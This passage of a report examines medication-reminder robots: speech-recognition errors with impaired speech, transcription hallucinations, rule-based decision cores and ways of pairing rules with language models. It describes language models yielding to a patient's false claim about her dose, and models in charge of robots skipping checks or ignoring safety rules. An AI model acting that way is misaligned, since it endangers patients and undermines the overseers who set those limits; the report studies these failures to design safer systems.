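| Older people without cognitive impairment | Alexa commands, read aloud | Whisper small and medium | about 12% | Cohn and colleagues |
| Mild cognitive impairment | The same commands | The same | about 14% | Cohn and colleagues |
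| Dementia | The same commands | The same | about 32% | Cohn and colleagues |
| Parkinson's disease | Mixed prompts | Whisper large-v2, unadapted | 17.1% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Parkinson's disease | Mixed prompts | Average of the five best entries | 10.1% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Mild dysarthria (2 people) | Phrases of three words or more | GPT-4o, the best of eight | 0.9% | Alsayegh and Masood |
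| Moderate dysarthria (2 people) | The same kind | Whisper large-v3, the best of eight | 17.7% | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Severe dysarthria (4 people) | The same kind | AssemblyAI, the best of eight | 51.8% | Alsayegh and Masood |
| After a stroke | Single words | Best fine-tuned Whisper | 26.4% | *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* |
| Malaysian speakers | Everyday speech, often in several languages | Whisper large-v3 | 31.8% | Zolkepli |
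| Speakers with added noise | Genuine speech at five noise levels | Whisper large-v3 | 34.5% | Zolkepli |

The rows come from different recordings and systems, so small differences between them mean little. For comparison, Zolkepli measured 3.5 per cent for large-v3 on clearly read English, the kind of figure suppliers tend to advertise.

The last two rows give only a rough idea of how well speech recognition works with accents and in hospital wards. The Malaysian speakers often switch between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil in one sentence, so the result combines the effects of accent and language switching. Zolkepli added the noise to recordings afterwards. A real ward also has other people talking, and a recogniser may accurately transcribe the patient in the next bed instead of the one using the robot.

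People with dementia had by far the most trouble with commands for devices, such as turning on a light. The result for reminders looks more encouraging, since the recognisers did about equally well with all three groups. But everyone was reading a script, and Cohn and colleagues expect a wider gap in spontaneous speech. Their analysis also left out people with severe impairment, some of whom could not finish the sentences, and two people with dementia who had difficulty saying "Alexa", the word that activates the device. A reminder robot can avoid the wake-word problem by speaking first and then listening.

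A group's average error rate is a poor prediction for a single patient. Among the four people with severe dysarthria, the average WER across all eight services ranged from 49 per cent for one man to 78 per cent for another. The winning entry in the 2025 competition averaged 9.6 per cent for speakers with Parkinson's disease, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so a few speakers fared much worse than the rest. It makes sense to test the recogniser on the patient's own voice before giving her the robot.

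Very short answers can be harder to recognise than continuous speech. In *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice*, the unadapted small version of Whisper got 96.5 per cent of words wrong when healthy people said single words, compared with 3.4 per cent for continuous speech in earlier work. A single word gives the decoder no surrounding text to use as context. Robots that ask patients to answer yes or no may have the same problem, although the test involved naming things, and a designer can use a simpler recogniser that chooses only between those two words. Alsayegh and Masood left out utterances of one or two words, so their figures can't show whether very short answers are harder to recognise.

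Quiet speech is another problem. People with Parkinson's disease often sound breathy, and some nearly whisper. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested real-time dictation systems and found that four of them, including Qwen's and Zoom's, left out between 26 and 32 per cent of whispered words. Every system in the main comparison had a word error rate of at most 2.5 per cent on normal speech. Missing words are especially awkward for a medication robot because the remaining words may still form a complete sentence.

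### What adaptation can improve

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of relevant recordings, helps a lot. In a second competition, in 2026, the organisers' baseline had a WER of 21.5 per cent on the first hidden test. The best entry from Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), described in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, reduced this to 11.7 per cent. Their live versions ran on ordinary processors with a combined typical delay of about 0.9 seconds, so a robot may not need to send a patient's voice to a distant server.

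Fine-tuning speech recognition helps the people who are hardest to understand the most, but their transcripts remain the least accurate. Nguyen and colleagues grouped 124 new speakers by how badly an unadapted Whisper model transcribed them. In the worst group, fine-tuning a different recogniser reduced the share of wrong characters from 52 to 31 per cent on sentences that were not in its training data. The researchers conclude that such systems should support human communication partners, not replace them.

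Familiar sentences made a larger difference than familiar voices. For new speakers, the fine-tuned model got 2.6 per cent of characters wrong in sentences from its training and 6.4 per cent in new ones, partly because the familiar sentences were shorter. So the model could learn to recognise a patient's usual "I've had my tablet" very reliably if the manufacturer trained it on that sentence, but it would still risk getting the name of a medicine her doctor prescribed yesterday wrong. A test that reuses the training sentences will overstate how accurately the robot recognises speech.

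A newer version of a speech recogniser may also be worse for some patients. On the first hidden test in the 2025 competition, Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 15.0 per cent and large-v3 had 21.1 per cent, although large-v3 does better on clearly read English. On a smaller scale, Nguyen and colleagues found that several changes with no effect on their overall average made recognition worse for slow or severely affected speakers. Anyone who updates a robot's recogniser should check accuracy for those patients separately.

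### Text that nobody said

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) brought wide attention to research on fabricated transcripts. In April and May 2023, the researchers used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, which holds recordings of people with and without the language disorder aphasia. According to Zolkepli, about 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the recording. Of these fabrications, 38 per cent were explicitly harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied a false authority. Fabrications were more common with speakers who made long pauses, as people with aphasia do. When the researchers reran the affected clips in December 2023, many of the fabrications no longer appeared.

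In an example printed by Koenecke (2024), a speaker said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella, but the speech recogniser's transcript added a knife and the killing of several people. A carer would notice that error at once. Ordinary-sounding fabrications are more dangerous in a medication robot, and they are common. According to Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, the invented text often consists of acknowledgements, conversational fillers or the closing lines of videos. If the robot asks "Have you taken your tablet?" in an empty kitchen and the recogniser outputs "Okay, thank you", a poorly designed interpretation step could count that as a yes.

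Later versions still produce text when there is no speech. Zolkepli tested three of OpenAI's models on 42 clips of room noise without speech. Large-v2 produced words for 86 per cent of them, large-v3 for 62 per cent and the faster turbo version for 60 per cent. Counting a stray full stop as output raises all three rates to 100 per cent, and such differences in counting are one reason published rates for the same model vary so widely. These tests did not use all the safeguards in OpenAI's own software. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala kept the standard no-speech filter on, and large-v3 still produced text for 44 per cent of 800 clips of everyday sounds. The small version did so for 24 per cent, so a larger model is not necessarily safer.

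These percentages come from recordings in which nobody talks, so they are not comparable with the 1 per cent in *Careless Whisper*, which comes from recordings of people talking. A robot that turns on its microphone after every reminder, whether or not the patient is in the room, will often record when nobody is talking.

Other recognisers also fabricate text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), whose title refers to whispered speech, tested several models on recordings of noise alone. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25 per cent of the files and FunASR for 29 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for the researchers' own model. *HALAS* (2026) collects fabrications that human annotators found in the output of seven modern recognisers on unprocessed business calls. All seven fabricated phrases, and the sets of phrases overlapped. Its tests also suggest that fabrications in natural speech are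 hard to detect automatically.

Several remedies reduce the problem, but most have drawbacks. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) ran a modified version of Whisper on the AphasiaBank files in which Koenecke and colleagues had found fabrications. The modified model produced no harmful fabrications but fell into loops on ten recordings. Deleting words that lasted less than a twentieth of a second could remove the loops.

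Another approach is to train a model to produce no text when nobody is speaking. A Malaysian version of Whisper whose training included audio without speech produced words for only 17 per cent of Zolkepli's room-noise clips. But it recovered only 41 per cent of phrases that people had spoken, compared with 70 per cent for OpenAI's large-v3. It also gave no output for 58 per cent of clips with repeated speech, so it might not transcribe a patient who says "no, no, no". Zolkepli obtained better results by training on both recordings without speech and recordings in which someone really says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model produced words for 2.4 per cent of the room-noise clips and recovered 83 per cent of the spoken phrases, but it still produced words for 48 per cent of real-world recordings without a voice.

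Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala alter the internal values of Whisper's decoder while it runs, but only when Whisper classifies the audio as probably containing no speech. This reduced the hallucination rate of Whisper large-v3 on everyday sounds from 44 to 8 per cent. Across the models and test sets, the method wrongly rejected 0.4 to 10 per cent of real speech.

A medication robot usually does less harm by rejecting a real answer than by fabricating a "yes", because it can ask again after a rejection, whereas a fabricated "yes" can end the reminders for that dose. Rejection becomes more harmful if the patient speaks so quietly that the robot rejects her every time. A filter placed before the recogniser can also discard quiet speech. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, a Whisper set-up with a voice detector that discarded supposedly silent audio lost about 39 per cent of whispered words. In *Addressing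 Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, a follow-up by the group behind *Careless Whisper*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) use the case of people with aphasia to call for audits that involve the affected communities. Such an audit would be more likely to catch the loss of quiet speech than a test with healthy volunteers.

### How language models misread and invent

In a robot with separate components, the language model receives a transcript of the patient's speech, not the audio. It produces text piece by piece, as Whisper's decoder does. This makes it flexible with everyday speech, but it can also make mistakes when the transcript is perfect.

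A language model can misread what a patient means. "I'll have it with my tea" states an intention but resembles a report of a dose. "Haven't I had that one already?" is a question, and quite possibly a sign of confusion, but it contains the words of a report. If two medicines are due at eight, "I've taken it" doesn't specify which one. A person would ask, but a language model will do so only if its instructions and output format allow for "unclear". If the only options are "taken" and "not taken", it has to guess.

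The model can also invent facts about medicines. Suppose a patient asks whether she may drink grapefruit juice with her blood-pressure tablet. Grapefruit interacts with some blood-pressure medicines and not with others, so the answer depends on the exact product. If nobody has told the model which product she takes, it can still give a fluent answer that fits a typical tablet, and the patient hears the same calm voice whether the answer is right or wrong. Supplying the official leaflet reduces the risk, but the model may still combine a true sentence from the leaflet with a dose from somewhere else.

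A speech recogniser's mishearing can lead to a wrong answer even when the language model invents nothing. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, while hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. If the recogniser confuses the two names, the language model may accurately describe a medicine that the patient doesn't take. Someone checking the answer against a drug reference would find no error, and would have to compare it with the patient's prescription to discover the mistake.

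Language models may also accept a user's false claim. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. For example, the patient might say, "My doctor told me to take two if I miss one," when her prescription is for one. The model receives both the prescription and her claim as text, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will follow the prescription. It may correct her at first and then agree when she repeats the claim more firmly.

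Training the language model to contradict a patient who says her dose has changed would not solve this problem, because she may be right; her doctor could have phoned that morning. The safe response is for the robot to keep to the recorded dose for now and pass her claim to a clinician. The robot can guarantee this only if the language model cannot change constraints such as the recorded dose.

### Sensitivity to wording

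A language model's answer can change with wording that should not matter. A patient who asks "Can I skip my medicine today?" may get a different answer from one who asks "It's fine to skip my medicine today, isn't it?", even though the medicine and the risk are the same.

Alsayegh and Masood tested four models that transcribe directly from audio, giving them either no instruction or one of three instructions to transcribe word for word. With severe dysarthria, the longest instruction reduced GPT-4o's word error rate from 60 to 53 per cent, mainly because the model stopped switching to other languages. The shorter instructions did about as well. The instructions did not consistently help Google's Gemini models, and with milder dysarthria they made Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly worse.

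Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested whether telling models about a patient's condition improves their transcripts. Using ten models and 11,218 recordings, they added the speaker's diagnosis and then progressively fuller ratings of the person's speech by clinicians. For most models, this changed almost nothing or made the transcripts worse. The largest increase in word error rate was 20 percentage points, in a version of Gemma 4 that reasons in text before it answers. Audio Flamingo 3 appeared to improve greatly, but only because without instructions it often described the recording instead of transcribing it.

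The researchers then gave two models the profile of a different patient, with the wrong diagnosis. The results were no worse than with the correct profile, and unrelated text of the same length worsened recognition nearly as much. The extra text itself, rather than its clinical content, evidently affected the models. Fine-tuning one of them on recordings of dysarthric speech cut its WER from 13.9 to 6.7 per cent, but adding the clinical profile improved that result by less than 0.1 percentage points. Including a patient's diagnosis in a robot's instructions therefore may not improve its recognition of her speech.

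Transcription tests of this kind don't measure how often a model gives wrong advice about medicines, and neither do the grapefruit and double-dose exchanges above, which are constructed examples. To find that rate, a manufacturer has to test its own model with its own instructions and list of medicines, asking each question in several wordings and including some that contain a false claim.

### Five parts in a row

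The exchange about the morning tablet passes through five parts, from the speech recogniser to the synthetic voice. Suppose each of them handles 98 out of 100 exchanges correctly, and a failure in one has no connection with a failure in another. The chance that all five work is then

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904

So about one exchange in ten contains an error in at least one part of the chain. A robot that speaks with the patient three times a day would have about two faulty exchanges a week, though many would be harmless, such as an oddly pronounced word. For 98 per cent of exchanges to be free of errors, each part would need to be right about 99.6 per cent of the time.

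A single weak part largely determines how well the whole chain works. If the recogniser conveys the right meaning in only 70 per cent of exchanges with a patient, the whole chain succeeds in about 65 per cent, even though the other four parts work as well as before. Spending money on a better voice or better wording would do little for her.

The 98 per cent in this calculation refers to whole exchanges, so it is not equivalent to a word error rate (WER) of 2 per cent. If each word had an independent 2 per cent chance of error, only 78 per cent of twelve-word answers would contain no errors (0.98^12), though most of the others would still convey what the patient meant. Converting a supplier's WER into a reliability figure for exchanges therefore requires checking which words the system gets wrong.

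In practice, failures are often connected. The television can spoil the recording and also distract the patient, so that she gives a confusing answer. If the same language model interprets her words and drafts the reply, one misunderstanding can affect both steps. These connections need not reduce the overall share of correct exchanges. Suppose five parts each fail in 2 per cent of exchanges. In the worst case, the failures never coincide and 90 per cent of exchanges are correct. If the failures are independent, the share is about 90.4 per cent, and if they always coincide, it is 98 per cent. But connected failures tend to affect the same patients and occur on the same noisy mornings.

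A more serious problem with the calculation is that engineers often test each component with clean input. An interpretation step that is right 98 per cent of the time with perfect transcripts may do much worse with transcripts of speech from a patient with severe dysarthria, in which case multiplying the separate test results would overstate the robot's accuracy. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) warns that coherent but fabricated transcripts can cause cascading failures in the language components that follow.

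Later parts of the chain can also repair an earlier mistake. When the recogniser drops the "not" from the patient's answer, the transcript reads "I have taken it yet, I'll have it after breakfast." The "yet" no longer fits, and a patient who had already taken her tablet wouldn't plan to take it after breakfast. A careful interpretation step could detect both clues and have the robot ask again. If it caught half of the recogniser's errors, the chain's success rate would rise from 90.4 to 91.3 per cent. One team in the 2025 competition used a language model to correct its transcripts and came fourth on WER, but it had also fine-tuned its recogniser, so it is unclear how much the correction helped. Moure and colleagues found that giving models an earlier transcript to improve, along with the clinical profile, brought no systematic benefit.

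The same step can just as easily hide the mistake. If a language model tidies the sentence into "I have taken it", it removes the only sign that something was wrong. The decision core then receives a clear report, and a carer who reads the sentence later has no reason to doubt it. Finding the faulty component therefore requires keeping the recogniser's original output beside the corrected version.

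Even the original output may not show where words were lost. *Beyond Word Error Rate* traced Qwen's missing whispered words to the audio path in the researchers' own installation, before the sound reached the model. For services that ran entirely on a supplier's servers, the researchers could not tell whether speech detection or recognition had lost the words, so they counted both as recognition errors.

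## Building a decision core that can be inspected

Speech recognisers and language models will keep making mistakes with some patients, but if their output goes to a decision core with readable rules, a nurse or an engineer can at least work out how a misheard word led to a wrong reminder. Researchers at Tufts University and their later collaborators designed several such cores for sorting a week's pills. Their first designs used decision trees, and a later one used a planner.

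### Graded help in the Tufts sorting robots

The Tufts robot is a Nao, a small humanoid placed across the table from the patient. The patient puts pills on a grid with a column for each day and rows for morning, noon, evening and bedtime. The robot's camera counts the pills of each colour in every compartment, and a program compares these counts with the correct arrangement.

The amount of help follows a scale from occupational therapy, the profession that helps people manage daily tasks. The therapists' manual has nine levels, from spoken encouragement to doing the whole task for the person. The robot uses only the first four, because help from level 5 upwards may involve touching the patient. The researchers added a level 0 for plain information. Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz (2019), in *Challenges in Designing a Fully Autonomous Socially Assistive Robot*, give examples of each:

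| Level | Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Information about the task | "You may begin sorting the pills now" |
| 1 | Encouragement | "Check the grid carefully" |
| 2 | A hint that something is wrong | "Make sure everything is on the right day" |
| 3 | A direct instruction | "Try removing the blue pills from Saturday" |
| 4 | An instruction with a gesture | The robot points at the compartment and explains that Saturday needs no blue pills |

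The aim is to give only as much help as the patient needs for the next correct step, because someone who is given every answer may come to depend on the robot.

The first version chose its remarks with a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no questions about the latest move and recent mistakes. The tree had 39 nodes (questions and outcomes). Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz, in *Designing a Social Robot to Assist in Medication Sorting*, tested this version with 11 students, who sorted sweets and made mistakes on purpose. All of them finished, and on average they rated their feeling of responsibility for the task 4.9 out of 5. The test is weak evidence that the robot can help someone who is actually confused, since the students knew when they were making a mistake.

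*Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task* (Wilson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a second version with a harder task. One label called for two pills with a meal but no more than two every other day, and the students had to remember a week's appointments. The robot also listened for keywords such as "done" and detected when the student looked up at it. The tree grew to 2,097 nodes, and a program generated much of it because building the first one by hand had taken so long. Technical faults stopped four of the 20 students from finishing. Half of the students worked with a simulated Nao on a screen, and their ratings did not differ significantly from the other half's, though the groups were too small to rule out a real difference.

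The robot keeps a running estimate of how much help the patient needs. Suppose the estimate is 1.5 when she puts a blue pill on Saturday, where it doesn't belong. The robot chooses the next level up, level 2, tells her to check the days, and raises the estimate to 2.0. She moves the pill to Friday, which is also wrong. The robot gives her a level 3 instruction to remove it and raises the estimate to 3.0. When she removes the pill, the estimate falls by only 0.1. She has to make eleven correct moves in all before the robot answers a mistake with a level 2 hint again. A therapist can check this behaviour by hand and, if eleven seems too many, ask for a different number.

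The robot's rules were readable, but its help was not good enough for patients. Ten people with Parkinson's disease sorted pills with the robot and gave it an average rating of 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 from the students, although the two tests differed slightly. Wilson and colleagues had kept the help to a minimum to protect people's independence, which suited students who rarely needed any. Seven of the ten patients wanted more instruction, and eight mentioned alarms, phones or other familiar technology, often as a better choice. At home, participants generally did not move their doses to fit appointments, so they found it confusing to sort pills around a schedule.

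One participant objected that "you get a medication change, and then he's obsolete." This is a weakness of a tree built for one sorting procedure and two kinds of pill. Size is also a weakness, because a pharmacist could read all 39 nodes of the first tree, but with 2,097 nodes she can realistically follow only the path of one decision at a time. Wilson and colleagues therefore suggested a planner, which could work out the sorting steps for new prescriptions and appointments.

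### The parts of the 2020 architecture

Jason Wilson, Leilani Gilpin and Irina Rabkina describe a design based on such a planner in *A Knowledge Driven Approach to Adaptive Assistance Using Preference Reasoning and Explanation*. The design has four main parts.

Preferences are logical statements in a fixed form. One form is:

`(prefers user (medicationBeforeActivityBy medtype distance))`

One form records how long before an activity the user likes to take a type of medicine. Another records the order in which she likes to sort her medicines, for example one medicine at a time or one day at a time. In the 2020 version, the user has to state her preferences, but the researchers planned to add a model that infers them from a few examples.

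A hierarchical task network breaks a large task into smaller ones until each step is one a person can carry out directly. Here, the task of sorting all the medicines breaks down into sorting each medicine, then into going through the days of the week, and finally into two basic steps, adding a pill and removing a pill. Conditions determine which steps are needed. If a pill is missing, the planner includes a step to add one. A day has too many pills if it contains more than the medicine's daily maximum. If a pill is in the wrong row, the planner includes a step to remove it and another to add it elsewhere. Prescription rules and preferences are both included as conditions. The resulting plan is an ordered list of the remaining steps.

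The Hint Engine chooses how the robot helps. It uses the user's progress, questions and gaze to estimate how much help she needs. Once the need is high enough, it requests a plan and looks up a remark that suits the plan's first step and the level of need. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (2022) explains that a preference changes how the robot helps only if it changes the first step of the plan. In an earlier extension, described in *Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots*, the Hint Engine also takes a justification from the task network, so the robot can suggest adding a pill and give a reason in the same remark.

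The Explanation Synthesizer answers the user's questions about a suggestion. It searches a database of common-sense facts for the main terms in the question, applies rules and preferences to what it finds, and assembles a chain of facts that supports the suggestion.

### Working through the levodopa example

In the example, the user must take levodopa, a medicine for Parkinson's disease, before physical activity. She has activities on Wednesday at 1 pm and Friday at 8 pm. She has already sorted her vitamin D and has just put one levodopa pill in Wednesday's noon compartment.

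The plan identifies each compartment by its column and row, both numbered from zero. Sunday is column 0, so Wednesday is column 3 and Friday is column 5. Morning is row 0, noon row 1, evening row 2 and bedtime row 3. The 1 pm activity falls in the noon row and the 8 pm activity in the bedtime row.

Wilson, Gilpin and Rabkina write that the misplaced pill is in Monday's column, but their plan refers to column 3, and the robot's remark also names Wednesday. This account follows the plan. They also give the time of the Friday class as both 6 pm and 8 pm, but only 8 pm fits the plan.

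| Preference | Plan | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One slot before the activity | `removePill Levodopa 3 1` | Take the pill out of Wednesday noon |
| | `addPill Levodopa 3 0` | Put one in Wednesday morning |
| | `addPill Levodopa 5 2` | Put one in Friday evening |
| Same slot as the activity | `addPill Levodopa 5 3` | Put one in Friday bedtime |

The correct row is the activity's row minus the preferred distance. With a preference of one slot earlier, Wednesday's pill belongs in row 1 − 1 = 0, the morning. It is in row 1, so it has to move. Friday's pill belongs in row 3 − 1 = 2, the evening, and that compartment is still empty.

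The user has said that she prefers one slot earlier, so the Hint Engine takes the first step of that plan. Because of her level of need, the robot gives a direct instruction, "Try removing a Levodopa from Wednesday." The alternative plan doesn't affect this instruction, but it lets the robot explain what would be different if she preferred to take the pill in the same slot. The Wednesday pill would then already be in the right place, and any help would concern Friday.

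Because the steps are readable, people can find faults in them. The network uses blocks of time, not clock times. If the user prefers to take her pill in the same slot as her class, her Friday pill for an 8 pm class goes into the bedtime compartment. She could then take it at ten, after the class, although the prescription requires her to take it before. A morning class causes a different problem because one slot earlier would be row −1, which the grid doesn't have. A designer would have to decide whether the previous day's bedtime counts as the earlier slot.

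The explanation also has gaps. When the user asks why she should remove the pill, the Explanation Synthesizer combines her preference with the calendar entry for 1 pm on Wednesday and a rule that classes 1 pm as afternoon, and concludes that the pill belongs on Wednesday before the afternoon. This is a poor reason to move it, because a pill in the noon compartment could also fit that description. One line of the final output also classes the user as an activity, although the reasoning trace had correctly given that class to the appointment. A language model could make the same mistakes in fluent prose, where they would be harder to notice.

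The 2020 paper is a proof of concept. Each part worked by itself, but the researchers had not fully connected them or tested the design with users. They left learning from feedback to future work, including the step where the robot checks with the user that it has understood a correction. The design also needs a language component to convert "Why Wednesday?" into the query `(onDate Levodopa Wednesday)`. If that component mistranslates the question, the robot will answer the wrong one, even though its rules are readable.

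Another problem is safety. The paper groups prescriptions, doctors' recommendations and personal preferences as sources of constraints, and the planner checks them all as conditions. In a real medication robot, each rule should also be labelled with its source and priority. Without these labels, the planner has no basis for choosing which rule to follow when a patient's preference conflicts with her prescription.

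### Three ways to use rules and language models

Engineers have tried very different ways of dividing the work between rules and language models. The most important difference is whether the rules or the model choose the next action.

| | Rules only | Language model in charge | Language model as translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chooses the next action | Written rules | The model | Written rules |
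| Unexpected wording from the patient | Often leads nowhere | Usually manageable | Usually manageable |
| What a pharmacist can check beforehand | Every rule | The instructions, but not whether the model will follow them | Every rule, and the kinds of fact the model may report |
| Typical failure | The robot can't use a reasonable answer | The model skips a check or invents a dose | The model passes on a false fact in the correct format |

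A pharmacy project at Åbo Akademi University in Finland shows why engineers stop relying on rules alone. *Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a social robot that advises customers on emergency contraceptive pills. The first version followed a fixed graph of conversation states and proved too rigid. A customer might say she has coeliac disease, while the project's medical table lists only "Severe Malabsorption Disorder". A programmer can link the two terms, but customers will always find other ways to describe their conditions.

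The newer prototype uses three language-model agents, which hold the conversation, assess the customer's conditions and look up suitable pills in a checked table. A written specification gives the goal of each step, its risk from 1 to 5, how to check that it succeeded and what to do if it did not. But a language model carries out the specification, and Sabel and colleagues noticed that it could respond with false confidence and skip a step when a conversation departed from the specification. They report no evaluation results, so a pharmacist who approved the specification would not know how often the robot follows it.

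*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models in charge of a humanoid robot that works near people. Across four models and 40 sessions, safety depended mainly on the model family. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave a proportionate response, such as limiting the robot's speed, where a rule called for one. The researchers recommend that ordinary program code enforce hard limits. They completed only the text-based tests and a preliminary repeat in simulation, and the rules concerned physical safety. The recommendation still suits medication well, because code can check limits such as a maximum dose or a minimum gap between doses.

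Some designs only let the language model choose from a list of approved actions. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes a care robot that works this way, with a fixed format for the details of each action. This prevents the model from inventing an action, but the model still decides which action to take and can choose the wrong one. For example, "Record levodopa as taken, Wednesday morning" could be a valid command even when the patient has taken nothing.

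When the language model is only a translator, it converts what the patient said into a message, and the rules determine what happens next. For the morning blood-pressure tablet, the checked data would include the dose, the ten o'clock limit, the shortest safe gap between doses, the clinician who set these values and the people who may change them. The model could send only a few kinds of message, such as "taken", "not taken", "wants to wait", "says the dose has changed" and "unclear", none of which could change the dose.

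If the model words the reply freely, it can also turn a correct decision into a wrong instruction. It is safer to put the medicine, dose and time into a fixed sentence and let the model phrase only the rest. *Assist-As-Needed*, the 2025 medication system on Pepper, limits its model less strictly. An event-driven policy sets the amount of help, and GPT-4o guides the patient through the steps.

### Results from systems with a translator

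The most detailed recent results come from cancer care, where guidelines are long and explicit. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents MedDEx, a system in which a language model reads a patient's record and fills in a fixed set of fields. A program applies the guideline to those fields, and the model then writes the treatment plan.

In one experiment, researchers gave a small language model and the program the same patient data and cancer stage, and compared which part of the guideline each selected. The program agreed with clinicians' plans in 79.9 per cent of cases. The model agreed in 38.3 per cent when given only a list of the options, and in 59.5 per cent when given the guideline's rules word for word. Prompting it to reason step by step did not help (58.3 per cent), and adding nine worked examples to that prompt reduced agreement to 35.4 per cent.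 The gap between the program and the model was small for cancers that had not spread and large for those that had.

The advantage of rules depends heavily on their input. In a different test on lung cancer cases, the same rules matched the clinicians' plans in 67.0 per cent of cases when the model filled in separate fields for the facts. Agreement fell to 24.7 per cent when the rules relied on a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the cancer stage. A medication robot should therefore fill in fields for the medicine, the time and whether the patient has taken it, rather than pass a summary of the conversation to its decision core.

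MedDEx beat the best alternative on a multiple-choice test by less than half a percentage point, because the guideline often allowed several answers and the model had to choose among them. Rules help only as far as they narrow the choice. For example, if a medication core allows a reminder either now or in an hour, the patient's preference should decide, and the designer has to write that down too.

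MedDEx was also fast, taking 1.1 seconds per case on the multiple-choice test. A system in which several model agents discuss each case took 152.3 seconds, which is too long to keep a patient waiting at a tablet.

Lu and colleagues used two of the newest commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to help write the program's rules. They then checked the code with audits and example cases, reviewed it themselves and froze it before the evaluation. Language models can therefore help build an inspectable core, provided that people check the rules before a patient depends on them. The study tested three small language models on written records, without a robot. The models also read the records poorly. Even with the program calculating the cancer stage, the system got the exact stage right in at most 32 per cent of cases.

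Two other studies show that translation into checked data is still imperfect. *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025), which concerns robots in general, gives 88 per cent as the apparent limit for translating generic tasks into formal logic without retraining the translation module. *Structuration Automatique de la Posologie en Français* (Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues, 2025) deals with French dosage instructions, which are much closer to what a medication robot needs. Its system uses an older text-analysis program first and calls a language model only if that program's confidence is below 0.8. The system reached 91 per cent accuracy.

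Many older patients take several medicines, so 91 per cent accuracy per instruction is not enough. If errors were independent, a list of eight instructions would be entirely correct only 47 per cent of the time (0.91^8). A pharmacist should therefore compare every entry with the original prescription before the robot uses it. This takes a few minutes for each new prescription, whereas nobody could check every sentence that a language model would later generate if it controlled the robot.

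### Doubtful answers and missing sensors

Even correct rules can do harm if they treat missing information as a fact. The review *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) finds that safety mechanisms in recent care robots are fairly modest. Some robots give a safer, prepared response when they can't classify what a person said. Few of the reviewed studies systematically report how their systems fail or how carers should step in when the robot is uncertain.

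The Tufts robot's speech recogniser accepted a short list of words and phrases and could class any other sound as an unknown word. This made it less likely to mistake a cough or a stray remark for "yes" or "done". The drawback was a very small vocabulary, and the robot could not respond when asked to repeat itself.

Sabel and colleagues use a similarity score to match a customer's words to the terms in their medical table. One agent accepts matches of 0.6 or higher, and a second agent checks the terms again with a threshold of 0.8. If several terms match, the system should ask the customer which one she means. The threshold can matter a great deal with drug names. Hydralazine and hydroxyzine, the blood-pressure medicine and the antihistamine from the earlier example, have the same letter in 8 of 11 positions. On that simple measure their similarity is 0.73, so one would be accepted for the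 other at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8. Other mistaken matches could still pass at 0.8, so the robot should read the full name back to the patient or show her a picture of the packet.

The intake record also needs a value for "unknown". Suppose the patient mumbles an answer at eight o'clock. If the core records the dose as taken, she may miss it. If it records the dose as not taken and tells her at nine to take her tablet, she may take a second one. With "unknown" in the record, the robot can say, "I'm not sure whether you've had your tablet. Please check the box before you take anything." If the next answer is unclear too, the robot should contact a carer and stop telling her to take the tablet.

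A blocked camera creates the same problem in sorting. If the patient's hand covers the Wednesday morning compartment, the camera can't count the pills there. If the program records zero, the task network will correctly produce a step to add a pill, which leads to a double dose on Wednesday. The program therefore has to distinguish an empty compartment from one the camera can't see, and the planner must not suggest adding a pill to the latter.

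During the tests with Parkinson's patients, the Tufts robot did not reliably detect when someone looked up at it. The researchers added a manual control so that a colleague in another room could signal when this happened. There is no such colleague at home, so the robot would have to work without the signal, for instance by offering a button for help.

Information can also go out of date between a decision and the action. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes checking a language model's plan first against the user's intentions and the applicable policies, then against the current state of the world, both before and during the action. It also proposes a further safety check that runs throughout. For a reminder, this means the robot reads the intake record again just before it speaks. If the patient's daughter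 entered the dose a minute earlier, the robot should cancel the reminder, even though it was correct when the core scheduled it.

### Lost connections and closed cloud services

A language model can also fail by never finishing. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* recommends a watchdog, a simple independent program that stops the model when it keeps calling other software without reaching a result. A medication robot needs a similar safeguard: a clock in the decision core should start the eight o'clock reminder, and if the language model hasn't supplied any wording within a few seconds, the robot should play a stored sentence. The Tufts researchers also recorded every sentence their simulated robot might need, though they did so because it had no voice of its own.

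Many robots send speech to a supplier's servers, so a broken internet connection can disable the recogniser, the language model and the voice at once. The decision core itself needs very little computing power and can run on the robot. A sensible design would divide the functions like this:

| Function | What happens without a connection |
|---|---|
| Timed reminders | They continue, using the stored schedule and recorded sentences |
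| Recording intake | It continues with "yes", "no" and "not sure" buttons on the screen |
| Questions about medicines | The robot says it can't answer and shows the pharmacy's telephone number |
| Alerts to a carer | They fail unless the robot has another route, such as a mobile connection |
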